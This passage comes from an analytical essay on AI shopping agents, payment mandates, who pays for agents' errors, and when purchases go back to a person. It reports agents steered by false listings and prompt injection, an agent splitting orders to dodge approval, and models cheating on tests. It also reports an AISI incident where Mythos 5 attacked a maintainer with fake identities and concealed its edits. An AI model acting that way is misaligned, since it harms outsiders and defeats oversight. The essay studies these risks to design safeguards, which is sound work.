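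A user who wants to show that the agent misread a request needs the original conversation, which the provider usually holds. Goodwin advises providers to keep retrievable records of what the consumer reviewed and authorised, and when. The advice is meant to protect providers and merchants, but a user who keeps a copy of those records could use it as evidence against them.

The bank may have neither the customer's request to the agent nor the contents of the basket. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. American Express wants to collect the request from the agent and the basket contents from the merchant. An executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that merchants can choose whether to share the basket. They will presumably be more willing to share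 it when it matches the request.

### Who should bear the loss

One answer is that the user should pay, because they chose to delegate, wrote or approved the terms, and benefit when things go well. Bearing the loss also gives users a reason to write careful terms. But they can't inspect the AI model, and even careful terms can't cover every event. A user who loses $2,000 because the terms didn't mention the weekend will include it next time, but thousands of others will still make the same mistake.

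One reason to make the agent's provider pay is that it can see such a mistake recur across many users and fix it once. PYMNTS reported that a New York enforcement attorney argued at The Clearing House's annual conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This would cover flights on the wrong weekend if the family could show that they had given the dates. It wouldn't clearly cover the hotel, because an agent that chooses a distant hotel when nobody has mentioned the beach hasn't exceeded its instructions. Providers might also respond by having their agents ask about every detail, which would bring back the approval prompts that mandates are supposed to replace.

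A card issuer could instead absorb the loss as a service to its customers. In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main conditions:

- The customer has paid with a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
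- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its software kit for developers.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of the purchase the customer wanted, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase deviates from that record.
- The customer has first tried to return the purchase, where a return is possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. But American Express may reject a claim if the customer's request was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can also change the terms or suspend purchases by agents at any time.

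Under these conditions, the family could probably claim for the flights if the authenticated record included the dates. They could claim for the hotel if they had asked for one within a mile of the beach, but probably not if they had asked for a "really nice" one. The policy covers purchases where the agent breaks recorded terms. If an authorised purchase meets every stated term but is still wrong, the customer would bear the loss.

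It isn't clear whether American Express's cover for agents' errors has started. In October, Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) described the company as still developing its system for checking an agent's purchase against the customer's wishes. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reported on 4 December that ChatGPT Wallet was the first product to use the company's kit. Apetrei's report mentions the card's ordinary protections, but no separate cover for agents' errors. Customers also approve every purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, so few of them could yet make the kind of claim the cover is meant for.

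Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays, for example by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose one holiday booking in 500 has the wrong dates and each mistake costs $2,000, an average loss of $4 per booking. If the provider can prevent half of these mistakes by spending 50 cents per booking on a better date check, the average loss falls by $2. Making the provider pay for wrong dates gives it a reason to add the check.

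Responsibility is hard to assign when one trip has several problems, because a different party can be best placed to prevent each one. The provider is best placed to check the dates. The family could easily have mentioned the beach. The airline knew that its counteroffer removed the checked bags and could easily have flagged the change. Deciding who was responsible for what after every disappointing holiday might cost more than the losses.

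Card companies avoided that problem when they introduced chip cards. Their liability shift made the party that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave merchants and banks a strong incentive to upgrade, and nobody had to investigate each theft because it was easy to establish who lacked a chip reader. A similarly simple rule for agents might make the provider pay whenever its agent makes a nonrefundable purchase that departs from the user's original request. That rule still wouldn't settle the cases of the pillar and the distant hotel, because a bad choice is harder to define than a missing chip.

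Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the standards will produce such a rule, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. The Consumer Bankers Association is more hopeful. It thinks the US government is unlikely to act immediately and may not need to, and it suggests private rules covering developers, merchants and banks. The chip-card example supports the association's view more than Wagman's, since the card industry imposed that shift on its own members. Card networks now have some power over agents' providers too. Visa requires these providers to register, enforce controls that reflect what the user delegated, and keep records. According to Goodwin, following such rules can protect a provider from the network's fines, but it doesn't stop a user from suing for breach of contract.

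For now, the sixth premise holds best when the user can return the goods or prove that the purchase broke a recorded term. It fails for the distant hotel if the booking is nonrefundable, because the family has no clear claim against the hotel, the card issuer or the agent's provider.

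## Risks that remain under a well-written mandate

Even when a mandate's terms are clear, ordinary code enforces them, and the user can revoke it at once, the agent can still do damage. Every mandate leaves the agent some choice, and most users write terms to protect themselves, not other people. For each risk below, it matters whether the mandate limits the loss, whether an attentive person would have noticed the problem on an approval screen, and whether redress can repair the harm.

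### False information that steers a choice

A user authorises an agent to buy running shoes for up to $150. A suitable pair costs $90, but a dishonest seller's listing persuades the agent to buy a $140 pair. The purchase still meets the mandate's terms on price, seller and goods.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested how easily false claims in a product listing could change what an agent chose under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run by default. A single false statement of fact in a listing moved the agent from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3% of attempts. The same approach had some success on all seventeen Google models they tried and on Google's consumer assistant.

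Developers can train a model to distrust the hidden instructions used in most prompt injection, but a false statement contains no instruction to distrust. The agent reasons sensibly from a false premise. One of two models from other companies was misled only 1.2% of the time, so resistance seems to be trainable. But resistance didn't correlate with price, company or general ability, so users have no easy way to pick a resistant agent.

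An earlier test, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), also steered a shopping agent's choices, though Louck and colleagues note that it covered only ten trials of one purchase. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight high for at least one way of deploying it. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built, because no complete public deployment existed. They conclude that if someone has manipulated the information an agent relied on, a purchase can have valid signatures and still not reflect what the user wanted.

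The mandate does limit the user's overpayment to the difference between the cap and the price of the cheapest suitable pair, which is $60 here. Suppose one search in 20 turns up a dishonest seller of this kind, the trick works 73.3% of the time, and each success costs the user $50. The average loss is then about $1.83 per purchase. If approving each purchase takes 50 cents' worth of time, approval is worthwhile only if the user catches more than 27% of the tricks that would otherwise succeed.

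Even an attentive user may struggle to spot the false claim, because the approval screen shows an ordinary pair of shoes at the advertised price. The agent's explanation, if it gives one, will probably repeat the claim. Louck and colleagues built a defence that blocks two other attacks without false alarms, but for this one it can only flag spending that the user hasn't authorised. It presumably wouldn't flag a $140 purchase under a $150 limit. The user's best protection is to return the shoes, but they would first have to find out that the claim was false.

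### Sellers who exploit an agent's habits

A seller that knows how agents choose may not need to lie. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers each wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and 300 restaurants competed to serve them. The customers' agents searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid.

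The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus its price. A meal that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other meal was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable meal for $18 scored 22, while a $15 meal at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating scored −15.

Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. A restaurant could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or cutting its prices. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total score also fell, by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, but by only 4.3% for GPT-4o.

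Some restaurants also used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injection. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time. An agent that is hard to deceive may therefore still not compare its options.

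In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found similar habits in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and varied prices, ratings and labels across 500 versions of the page for each type of product. All three models they tested favoured the top row but preferred different columns. Their statistical model estimates that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

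Sellers could exploit such preferences by rewriting their product descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite a product's description, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping agent. The gain was significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

The newest models in the study made almost no mistakes when told to keep to a budget, colour or brand. Their habits still affected the choices that the instructions left open, and a mandate leaves the same kinds of choices open. For example, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. A cap limits the cost of such mistakes. An approver who sees only the chosen product can't correct them, but showing two or three alternatives as well would help.

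Manipulative page design differs in that its effects sometimes appear in the basket. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ibrahim and Bianchi, 2025) tested six web agents on three models and found that a single manipulative design succeeded 41% of the time on average. OpenAI's Operator did better in the experiment described earlier, so the risk depends heavily on the agent. If a pre-ticked box adds $12 of insurance to a flight, an attentive user can spot the charge on an itemised approval screen. A mandate that permits one ticket and nothing else can also block it, if the airline lists the insurance separately. Neither safeguard helps much if the box instead signs the user up for marketing emails and the checkout doesn't mention it.

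These shopping experiments date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Tests that Louck and colleagues published in September 2026 suggest that sellers can still influence agents' choices.

### When sellers pay the agent's provider

The losses in *Magentic Marketplace* came from agents' mistakes, since no customer's agent had a reason to favour a particular restaurant. A commercial provider might have such a reason. Suppose it earns $6 whenever its agent buys a certain $95 kettle, and nothing when the agent buys an equally good $80 kettle. If 1,000 users each set a limit of $100, the provider can earn $6,000 by having its agent buy them all the $95 kettle. The users would spend $15,000 more than necessary in total, and every purchase would comply with its mandate.

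A user who approves each purchase is unlikely to detect that a private payment to the provider has influenced the agent's choice, because a $95 kettle is a reasonable thing to buy. Allouah and colleagues found that agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored, but a product promoted through a private payment has no such label. Only a comparison across many purchases would reveal the influence. An auditor could give the agent the same request hundreds of times, with the kettles in random positions, and measure how often it chose each one.

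AI agents can favor particular products even when no commission is involved. Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time, though nobody had paid to influence the choice. To show that commission was responsible for an agent's choices, an auditor would have to know which products earned it and compare the agent's choices with and without it.

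A mandate could require the provider to disclose commissions or forbid the agent from buying products that earn them, but the software checking the purchase can't enforce either term unless it knows about the commission. Shajari points out that writing down a requirement doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. Users could seek compensation if the provider had promised to act only in their interest, but each claim would be worth $15, and users would be unlikely to learn they had one.

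### Terms the user never mentioned

Clear terms can still omit something important. Suppose the mandate for the Friday flight allows any fare under $600 on three itineraries but doesn't specify whether the ticket must be refundable. One itinerary costs $540 nonrefundable or $565 refundable, and the agent buys the cheaper ticket. If the trip falls through the next day, the user loses $540 to save $25. The refundable fare would have been better if the chance of cancelling was above roughly 5%.

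An attentive approver could catch a nonrefundable fare if the screen said "nonrefundable" beside the price. The mandate limits the loss to the ticket price, but the user can't get that money back. Once users know about the problem, they can allow only refundable fares. Wallets could also make that the default, so that users take the risk only if they choose to.

Data sharing is harder to limit because a spending cap doesn't cover it. An agent comparing insurance quotes might send a user's date of birth, address and medical history to ten companies before it spends anything. The user can later cancel the policy but can't undo the disclosure. An approval request that names the data and the recipient gives an attentive user a chance to refuse.

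Even a detailed payment mandate may come into force too late to protect users' payment details. In AP2, an agent can look up the available payment methods before there is a basket, when no payment mandate can yet apply. Louck and colleagues found that a malicious seller could exploit this lookup to make the agent retrieve another user's payment details in 90% of attempts on the default models. They propose restricting lookups at the wallet instead, by tying each one to the session that requested it and keeping other users' identifiers out of the agent's reach.

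### Following the letter and missing the purpose

An agent may also follow a rule in a way that defeats the reason for it. Suppose a company requires its agent to ask before spending more than $500, so that a manager sees every large purchase. The agent needs a $900 computer and buys it as two orders, $450 for the main unit and $450 for the screen and accessories. Each order is below the threshold, so the manager never sees the purchase.

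A human employee could do the same, but would probably expect to get into trouble. Shajari argues that organisations can give staff broad permissions partly because professional norms, supervision and the risk of losing a job discourage people from using all of them. Software can't lose a job, so a company can't assume that its agent will hold back as an employee would.

Capable models sometimes look for loopholes in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that every model in one analysis of cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks this is because training methods also matter. These results are only indirect evidence about how agents behave when shopping, where they can usually complete the task honestly.

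In the computer example, the company could apply the threshold to the total the agent spends on one project in a week. Having the manager approve every order would also give them a chance to notice the workaround, especially if the two requests arrived together. Neither measure helps if the agent gets around the threshold's purpose in a way nobody has considered, such as renting the computer for $80 a month.

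Small purchases can add up even if the agent isn't trying to get around a spending limit. If it buys 30 useful apps in a month at $9 each, it spends $270. A user who approves them one at a time may find each worth $9 and never consider the total. A $100 monthly budget, which AP2 supports, stops the agent after 11 apps.

A budget limits only spending, however. The same 30 apps may leave the user's email address with 30 companies, each of which could expose it in a data breach. The mandate could also cap the number of new companies the agent may deal with each month, but few users would think to add that limit.

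### An agent that attacked a stranger's project

Spending limits give even less protection to people who aren't party to the mandate. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in which an agent had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs involved its Claude Mythos 5 model, which was used in 43 runs overall. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

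In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

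The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to succeed.

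AISI researchers later replayed the attack to find out what would have stopped it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started with the summary the model was using to keep track of its long task, taken from just before the malicious submission. They added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue. A simulator supplied the responses, so nothing reached the internet.

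Even with 16 such statements in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. The model might obey more reliably if the prohibition came directly from its user, since people don't normally give orders through a summary.

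When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 separately, it needed about four of the statements to say, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its actions. An agent could give the right answer when a company asked whether it understood its mandate, and still break the terms.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% or lower for the other six, and zero for two of them. Newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the responses it received were fabricated, so its result is also hard to interpret.

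These findings all concern hacking tasks, but agents have also harmed outsiders during other kinds of tasks. Anthropic describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into accepting it. In a separate review of its own security incidents, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from.

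None of this would have violated a spending cap, because submitting code and publishing a post can both be free. A mandate could have prevented the attack on the maintainer if software outside the agent had let it connect only to approved sites and blocked it from posting there. But those restrictions work only for tasks that don't require contacting strangers. An agent that sells furniture or arranges interviews has to write to people its user has never met.

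An attentive approver at AISI would probably have refused to let the agent create a fake identity. But an approver might not have stayed attentive through such long runs, since people rarely refused a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts. The approval step that did work was on the maintainer's side, where a person must review outside code before the project accepts it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases little except human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

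### Agents that obey their users and harm a market

Buying agents could also hurt other people without breaking any rule. Suppose two restaurants use agents to bid for 100 crates of tomatoes from the same farm each day. A crate is worth $30 to either restaurant, so competition should push the price close to $30. If both agents bid $20, they get 50 crates each, and each restaurant gains $500 a day at the farm's expense.

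One agent could bid slightly more, win all 100 crates and gain almost $1,000 that day. But if the other agent then bids up to $30 every day afterwards, neither restaurant gains anything from then on. Let δ be the value today of a dollar gained tomorrow. Keeping to $20 is the better strategy when:

500 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,000

This holds whenever δ is at least 0.5. For daily purchases δ is close to 1, so two agents that learn from each other's bids could settle on $20 without exchanging a message. The farm would then lose $1,000 a day. If the restaurant owners had agreed on the price themselves, they would have formed an ordinary cartel, but each has only told an agent to buy tomatoes cheaply.

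The calculation shows that the incentive exists, but not whether today's agents respond to it. *Magentic Marketplace* couldn't have revealed such behaviour, because its agents didn't learn from earlier rounds. A spending cap would not prevent it, and an owner asked to approve tomatoes at $20 would gladly do so. Only someone who could compare bids across buyers, such as a competition authority, could notice it.

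Agents can also cause trouble by all doing the same thing at once. Davidovic and Tourpe list highly correlated automated behaviour across markets among the risks of letting agents start payments. For example, if 500 travellers have told their agents to buy when a fare falls below $600, all 500 agents will try to buy the last 30 seats within seconds of the drop. The 470 that fail then move to the next cheapest flight, and its price rises for everyone. If savers told their agents to move money to whichever bank paid the most interest, a rate change at one bank could start a rush of withdrawals from another.

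Users who rely on the same model will tend to act alike even if their mandates differ. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash substantially changed which products it bought and shifted its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. If 20,000 households bought groceries through one model and an update moved a fifth of their orders, a supplier could lose 4,000 orders overnight even though no household had changed its mind.

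Real-time approval would slow such a rush even if nobody judged the purchase well, because some people would answer in a minute and others much later. Mandates could have the same effect by making each agent wait a random time of up to an hour, which would spread 500 requests out to about eight a minute. But a traveller whose agent waited would probably lose the seat to one whose agent didn't, so few users would choose the delay.

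### Which safeguard handles which risk

The table assumes a well-enforced mandate and an attentive approver. Real approvers miss much of what the third column credits them with.

| Risk | Does the mandate limit the loss? | Would an attentive approver notice? | Can redress cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller's false claim steers the choice | Yes, to the amount overpaid under the cap | Rarely | Often, if the user learns of the lie |
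| The agent takes the first or best-placed offer | Yes, to the amount overpaid under the cap | Only if the screen shows alternatives | Only if the user can return the goods |
| A manipulative page adds an unwanted item | Yes, if the terms list the permitted items | Usually, if the screen lists them too | Often |
| A seller pays the agent's provider | Yes for each user, but not in total | No | Only if someone uncovers the payment |
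| The fare is nonrefundable | Only to the ticket price | Yes, if the screen displays the condition | No |
| The agent shares personal data | No, unless the terms cover data | Yes, if the screen names the data and recipient | No |
| The agent splits a purchase to avoid a step-up | Yes, if the threshold applies to the total | Probably | Only if the user can return the goods |
| Small purchases add up | Yes, with a total budget | Rarely | In part |
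| The agent attacks a stranger | No, unless the terms restrict contact | Often, if the request is plain | Seldom |
| Buying agents hold down a price | No | No, and the user gains | Only if an authority acts |
| Many agents act at once | Only what each user spends | No | Seldom |

Real-time approval works better than a mandate when a single action looks wrong but no term excludes it, as with the nonrefundable fare, the medical history and the fake identity. These cases become rarer as people learn what to exclude, because a refundable-only rule or a list of permitted recipients blocks the same problem every time. The first occurrence will still get through, and if it exposes data or deletes files, it may already have done serious harm.

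A mandate works better than real-time approval when each action looks harmless but the total does damage. A running budget catches 30 small purchases or a split order more reliably than a person who considers each request separately. In practice, a mandate also catches unwanted extras better, because the software compares every item in the basket with the list, even on the fiftieth purchase.

Neither a mandate nor real-time approval stops false claims, an agent's habit of taking the first offer, secret commissions, price-fixing or stampedes. A mandate's spending cap reduces what each user loses to the first three, a modest advantage, but it doesn't help the agent choose a better product. These problems call for someone who can look beyond one user's purchases, such as a marketplace that verifies its listings or an auditor who tests the agent.

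### Whether harm to others counts against mandates

A defender of mandates could object that some of these risks also exist under real-time approval. If a restaurant owner would approve tomatoes at $20, requiring approval doesn't protect the farmer either, so the farmer's loss is no reason to prefer approval to a mandate.

The objection is largely right about price-fixing, but it does not contradict the substitution claim, which compares only how well advance mandates and real-time approval protect the principal. A mandate could protect the principal as well as real-time approval does while the agent harms other people.

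It works less well for the attack on the maintainer. A person who approves each action will sometimes refuse one that would hurt a stranger, because the request is plainly wrong or because they fear blame. A mandate removes that chance of refusal unless its terms provide a substitute.

Mandates can also increase the harm when approvers would refuse nothing, because they let agents do more. The expected number of harmful actions in a day is:

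*n* × *p* × (1 − *q*)

The number of outsiders harmed depends on how many actions the agent takes, how likely each action is to harm an outsider, and what share of harmful actions the safeguard stops. Suppose one action in 1,000 would harm an outsider, and neither real-time approval nor a mandate stops any of these. A user who can approve 40 actions a day will let through one harmful action every 25 days on average. An agent that takes 4,000 actions a day under a mandate will average four harmful actions a day, which is 100 times as many, even though the risk per action is the same.

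The larger number of actions may also bring 100 times the benefit, which could justify the increase if the same people received both the benefit and the harm. But the user gets the benefit while strangers bear the harm, so the user has little reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to stop approving each action. A mandate can reduce the number of actions by limiting how many strangers the agent may contact in a day. The user gains almost nothing from that limit, so a platform, an insurer or the law would probably have to require it.

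## When the decision should go back to a person

A mandate can let the agent make routine purchases and require it to ask the user about the rest. It is hard to decide which purchases justify asking.

### A rule for when to ask

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong and *L* the loss that nobody can recover if it is. Let *q* be the chance that the user notices the mistake when asked, and *c* the cost of asking, mostly the user's time. Asking prevents an average loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when:

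*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one flight booking in 100 is wrong and a question costs $1 of the user's time.

| Booking | *q* | *L* | Benefit of asking | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 nonrefundable flight, careful user | 50% | $600 | $3.00 | Yes |
| $600 nonrefundable flight, user who barely looks | 5% | $600 | $0.30 | No |
| $600 flight with a 90% refund, careful user | 50% | $60 | $0.30 | No |

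Whether an agent asks for approval should therefore depend on how much money the person could not get back, rather than on the price. A $210 nonrefundable ticket may need approval even though a $500 coat that the shop will take back does not.

The same formula gives a step-up threshold of *c* / (*p* × *q*), which is $200 for the careful user and $2,000 for the user who barely looks. The less attentive user gets fewer questions because questions do little for that user. A lower cap or a refundable-only rule would protect them better.

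People also refuse purchases they should have approved. In Yan's experiment, when participants had to approve each action, about 6% of the actions the task required did not go ahead. If refusing a good fare costs the user $10, this adds about 59 cents to the cost of each question, but the careful user still gains from being asked about the $600 flight.

The rule compares asking with acting, but leaves out the option of forbidding the action. Suppose a command has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth $1 million, an expected loss of $100. If asking costs $1 and the reviewer catches 14% of such commands, asking reduces the expected loss by $14, so the rule favours asking. But an expected loss of $86 per command remains, and it would be better to keep the agent away from the data. The rule also doesn't count harm to strangers unless *L* includes their losses.

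### Why fewer questions can protect more

The value of *q* depends on how often the agent asks. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% later. Suppose an agent makes 60 nonrefundable purchases in a month, 50 at $20 and 10 at $600, and 1% of them are wrong.

| What the agent asks about | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
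| All 60 purchases | 5% | $3.50 | $60 |
| The ten large purchases | 17% | $10.20 | $10 |
| The ten large purchases | 50% | $30.00 | $10 |

Asking about ten purchases prevents about three times as much loss as asking about all 60, even at the lower catch rate. A question about a $20 purchase takes the user's time and makes them less likely to catch a mistake in a $600 one. The size of this effect is uncertain because Anthropic's figures come from shell commands rather than purchases. At a 17% catch rate, even the ten questions prevent barely enough loss to justify the user's time.

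The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) reports that payments above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. Requiring a person to approve payments above that amount would skip more than half the cases and still cover nearly all the losses. These figures are for scams, not agents' mistakes, and they don't show how many legitimate payments the threshold would interrupt.

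An unfamiliar seller, like a high price, is a useful trigger for human approval. If a first purchase from an unknown seller is ten times as likely to be wrong, the careful user's threshold falls from $200 to $20. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard described in PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. It also records the terms the merchant offered and the agent accepted. If the approval screen displays those terms, the user is more likely to notice that a fare is nonrefundable.

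### Notice and delay

An agent can also send notice of a purchase and go ahead unless the user objects. If the user doesn't respond, the purchase goes through, whereas a step-up would have stopped it. A notice takes less effort from users than a step-up, but it protects only those who read it in time.

Suppose a notice costs the user 10 cents of attention and prompts an objection to 20% of mistakes, compared with $1 and 50% for a question. With one purchase in 100 wrong, the net benefit of a notice is 0.002*L* − $0.10, and that of a question is 0.005*L* − $1. This produces three tiers:

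| Unrecoverable loss | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
| Under $50 | The agent acts and sends a receipt |
| $50 to $300 | The agent gives notice and waits for objections |
| Over $300 | The agent asks |

The boundaries depend heavily on whether notices prompt 20% of the objections they should. In field trials published in 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested renewal notices on more than 300,000 home and motor insurance customers. Showing last year's premium beside the new one led 11% to 18% more customers to switch insurer or negotiate. This increase is relative, so if 20 customers in 100 would have acted anyway, about 22 to 24 would with the better notice. Simpler wording, leaflets and reminders had little or no effect.

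Those trials concerned an annual bill, often for hundreds of pounds, so daily notices from an agent would probably do worse. The trials also suggest that an agent's notice could show the user's request beside the purchase, just as showing the old premium let customers see the increase without any work. For example, the notice could say, "You asked to be home by Friday evening. This flight lands on Saturday."

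Notifying the payer works only if the payment can be delayed. In April 2026 the RBI proposed a one-hour hold on transfers above ₹10,000 to individuals and small firms, during which the payer could cancel for any reason. UK payment companies can already delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore's banks impose a delay of at least 12 hours after certain risky steps, such as activating digital banking on a new device.

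A delay gives a deceived person time to think and a bank time to investigate. RBI's proposal would let payers exempt a transaction or a payee from the delay, and the paper acknowledges that fraudsters may talk victims into doing so. A hijacked agent could also request an exemption, so only the user should be able to grant one, on a screen the agent can't control.

A delay can also make the user miss the purchase. If the fare for the Friday flight falls to $540 on Wednesday morning, it may rise again within the hour. The user could reserve the seat while the purchase is on hold, if the airline offers that.

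Periodic renewal requires the person to reconfirm the mandate itself rather than approve a single purchase. It catches outdated consent that would not show up in any single purchase, but only if renewal is frequent. In the subscription study by Einav and colleagues, annual renewal removed less than a quarter of the extra revenue that sellers earned from subscribers' inattention.

### India's rules for recurring payments

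India combines most of these arrangements in one system. RBI's *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since 21 April 2026, replaced eight earlier circulars on e-mandates, which are standing instructions for recurring payments by card, prepaid account or the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant-payment system. A mandate passes through these steps:

1. The customer registers it with an additional factor of authentication, a further proof of identity beyond the issuer's normal process. The mandate must have a validity period, and if the amount can vary, the customer can set a maximum for each payment.
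2. The first payment also needs this authentication, which the customer can combine with registration.
3. At least 24 hours before each later debit, the card issuer or bank sends a notice with the merchant's name, the amount and the time. The customer can opt out of that payment or the whole mandate.
4. A payment above ₹15,000, roughly $160, needs fresh authentication. The limit is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills.
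5. After the debit, the customer receives a second notice, which explains how to complain.

The higher limit makes sense under the rule for when to ask. The customer already knows the insurer, so *p* is low, and an unanswered question could leave a premium unpaid, so *c* is high. NPCI's *Circular RuPay AutoPay AFA Limit enhancement and compliance* records that the ordinary limit rose from ₹5,000 to ₹15,000 in June 2022. Saha's *RBI enhances limit for e-mandates on credit/debit cards to Rs 15,000* reports that customers had complained about the old limit on social media.

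Some of the framework's rules would serve an agent's user badly. It sets no limit on the number or total of payments, so ten debits of ₹14,000 would need no fresh authentication, although the customer would receive ten notices. It also exempts e-mandate payments from any other limits the customer has set. Issuers may carry existing mandates over to replacement cards, so a new card would not prompt customers to reconsider their payments, which is how many American subscriptions ended. Opting out requires authentication, which keeps strangers from interfering but makes it harder for the customer to object.

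The rules cover recurring payments, so they don't apply to a single flight. If they did, the 24-hour notice would delay buying a fare found on Wednesday morning until Thursday, after the mandate had expired. The notice suits bills with a known date much better than bargains.

### What happens to Indian mandates in practice

Most attempts to collect money under UPI mandates fail. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, publishes results by bank in its *Ecosystem Statistics*. In September 2024, State Bank of India approved 29.4% of 108.7 million attempted debits. It declined 69.6% for what NPCI calls business reasons, such as insufficient funds or a breached limit, and 1% for technical ones. The ten banks with the most attempts approved about 89 million of 345 million, or 26%.

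These figures probably exaggerate how many bills go unpaid, because a merchant that tries four times and succeeds once adds three failures for a bill that was paid. NPCI's figures by payment provider, which count far fewer attempts, show about 94% approved in the same month. Both sets show roughly 120 million successful payments.

Between 55% and 90% of automated payments still failed in August 2025, depending on the bank, and businesses were returning to cards, according to Salman SH's *UPI AutoPay’s endless woes forcing an industry rethink* (2025). The top ten banks handled about 1.6 billion mandate transactions in May 2026, up from 577 million a year earlier, according to Angel One's *NPCI Plans Unified E-Mandate Tracking Feature Across All UPI Payment Apps*.

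None of these figures includes customers who read a notice and opted out, so they can't show whether the notices work. They do show that payments under a mandate can fail, and if an agent's purchases failed this often, its user might end up with no flight rather than the wrong one.

Complaints also increased late in 2025, when UPI users reported recurring debits they hadn't authorised and mandates they struggled to cancel. RBI asked NPCI to investigate, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026). NPCI had already met payment apps and merchants in December to examine whether their screen designs contributed to the problem. If they did, strong authentication at registration would not have helped customers who misunderstood the screen.

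Official fraud figures raise the same doubt about authentication. Reports of digital payment fraud in India rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and the amount involved rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion. The RBI considers account takeovers negligible and attributes most fraud to payments that victims make and authenticate themselves. The figures cover digital payments in general and do not count e-mandates separately.

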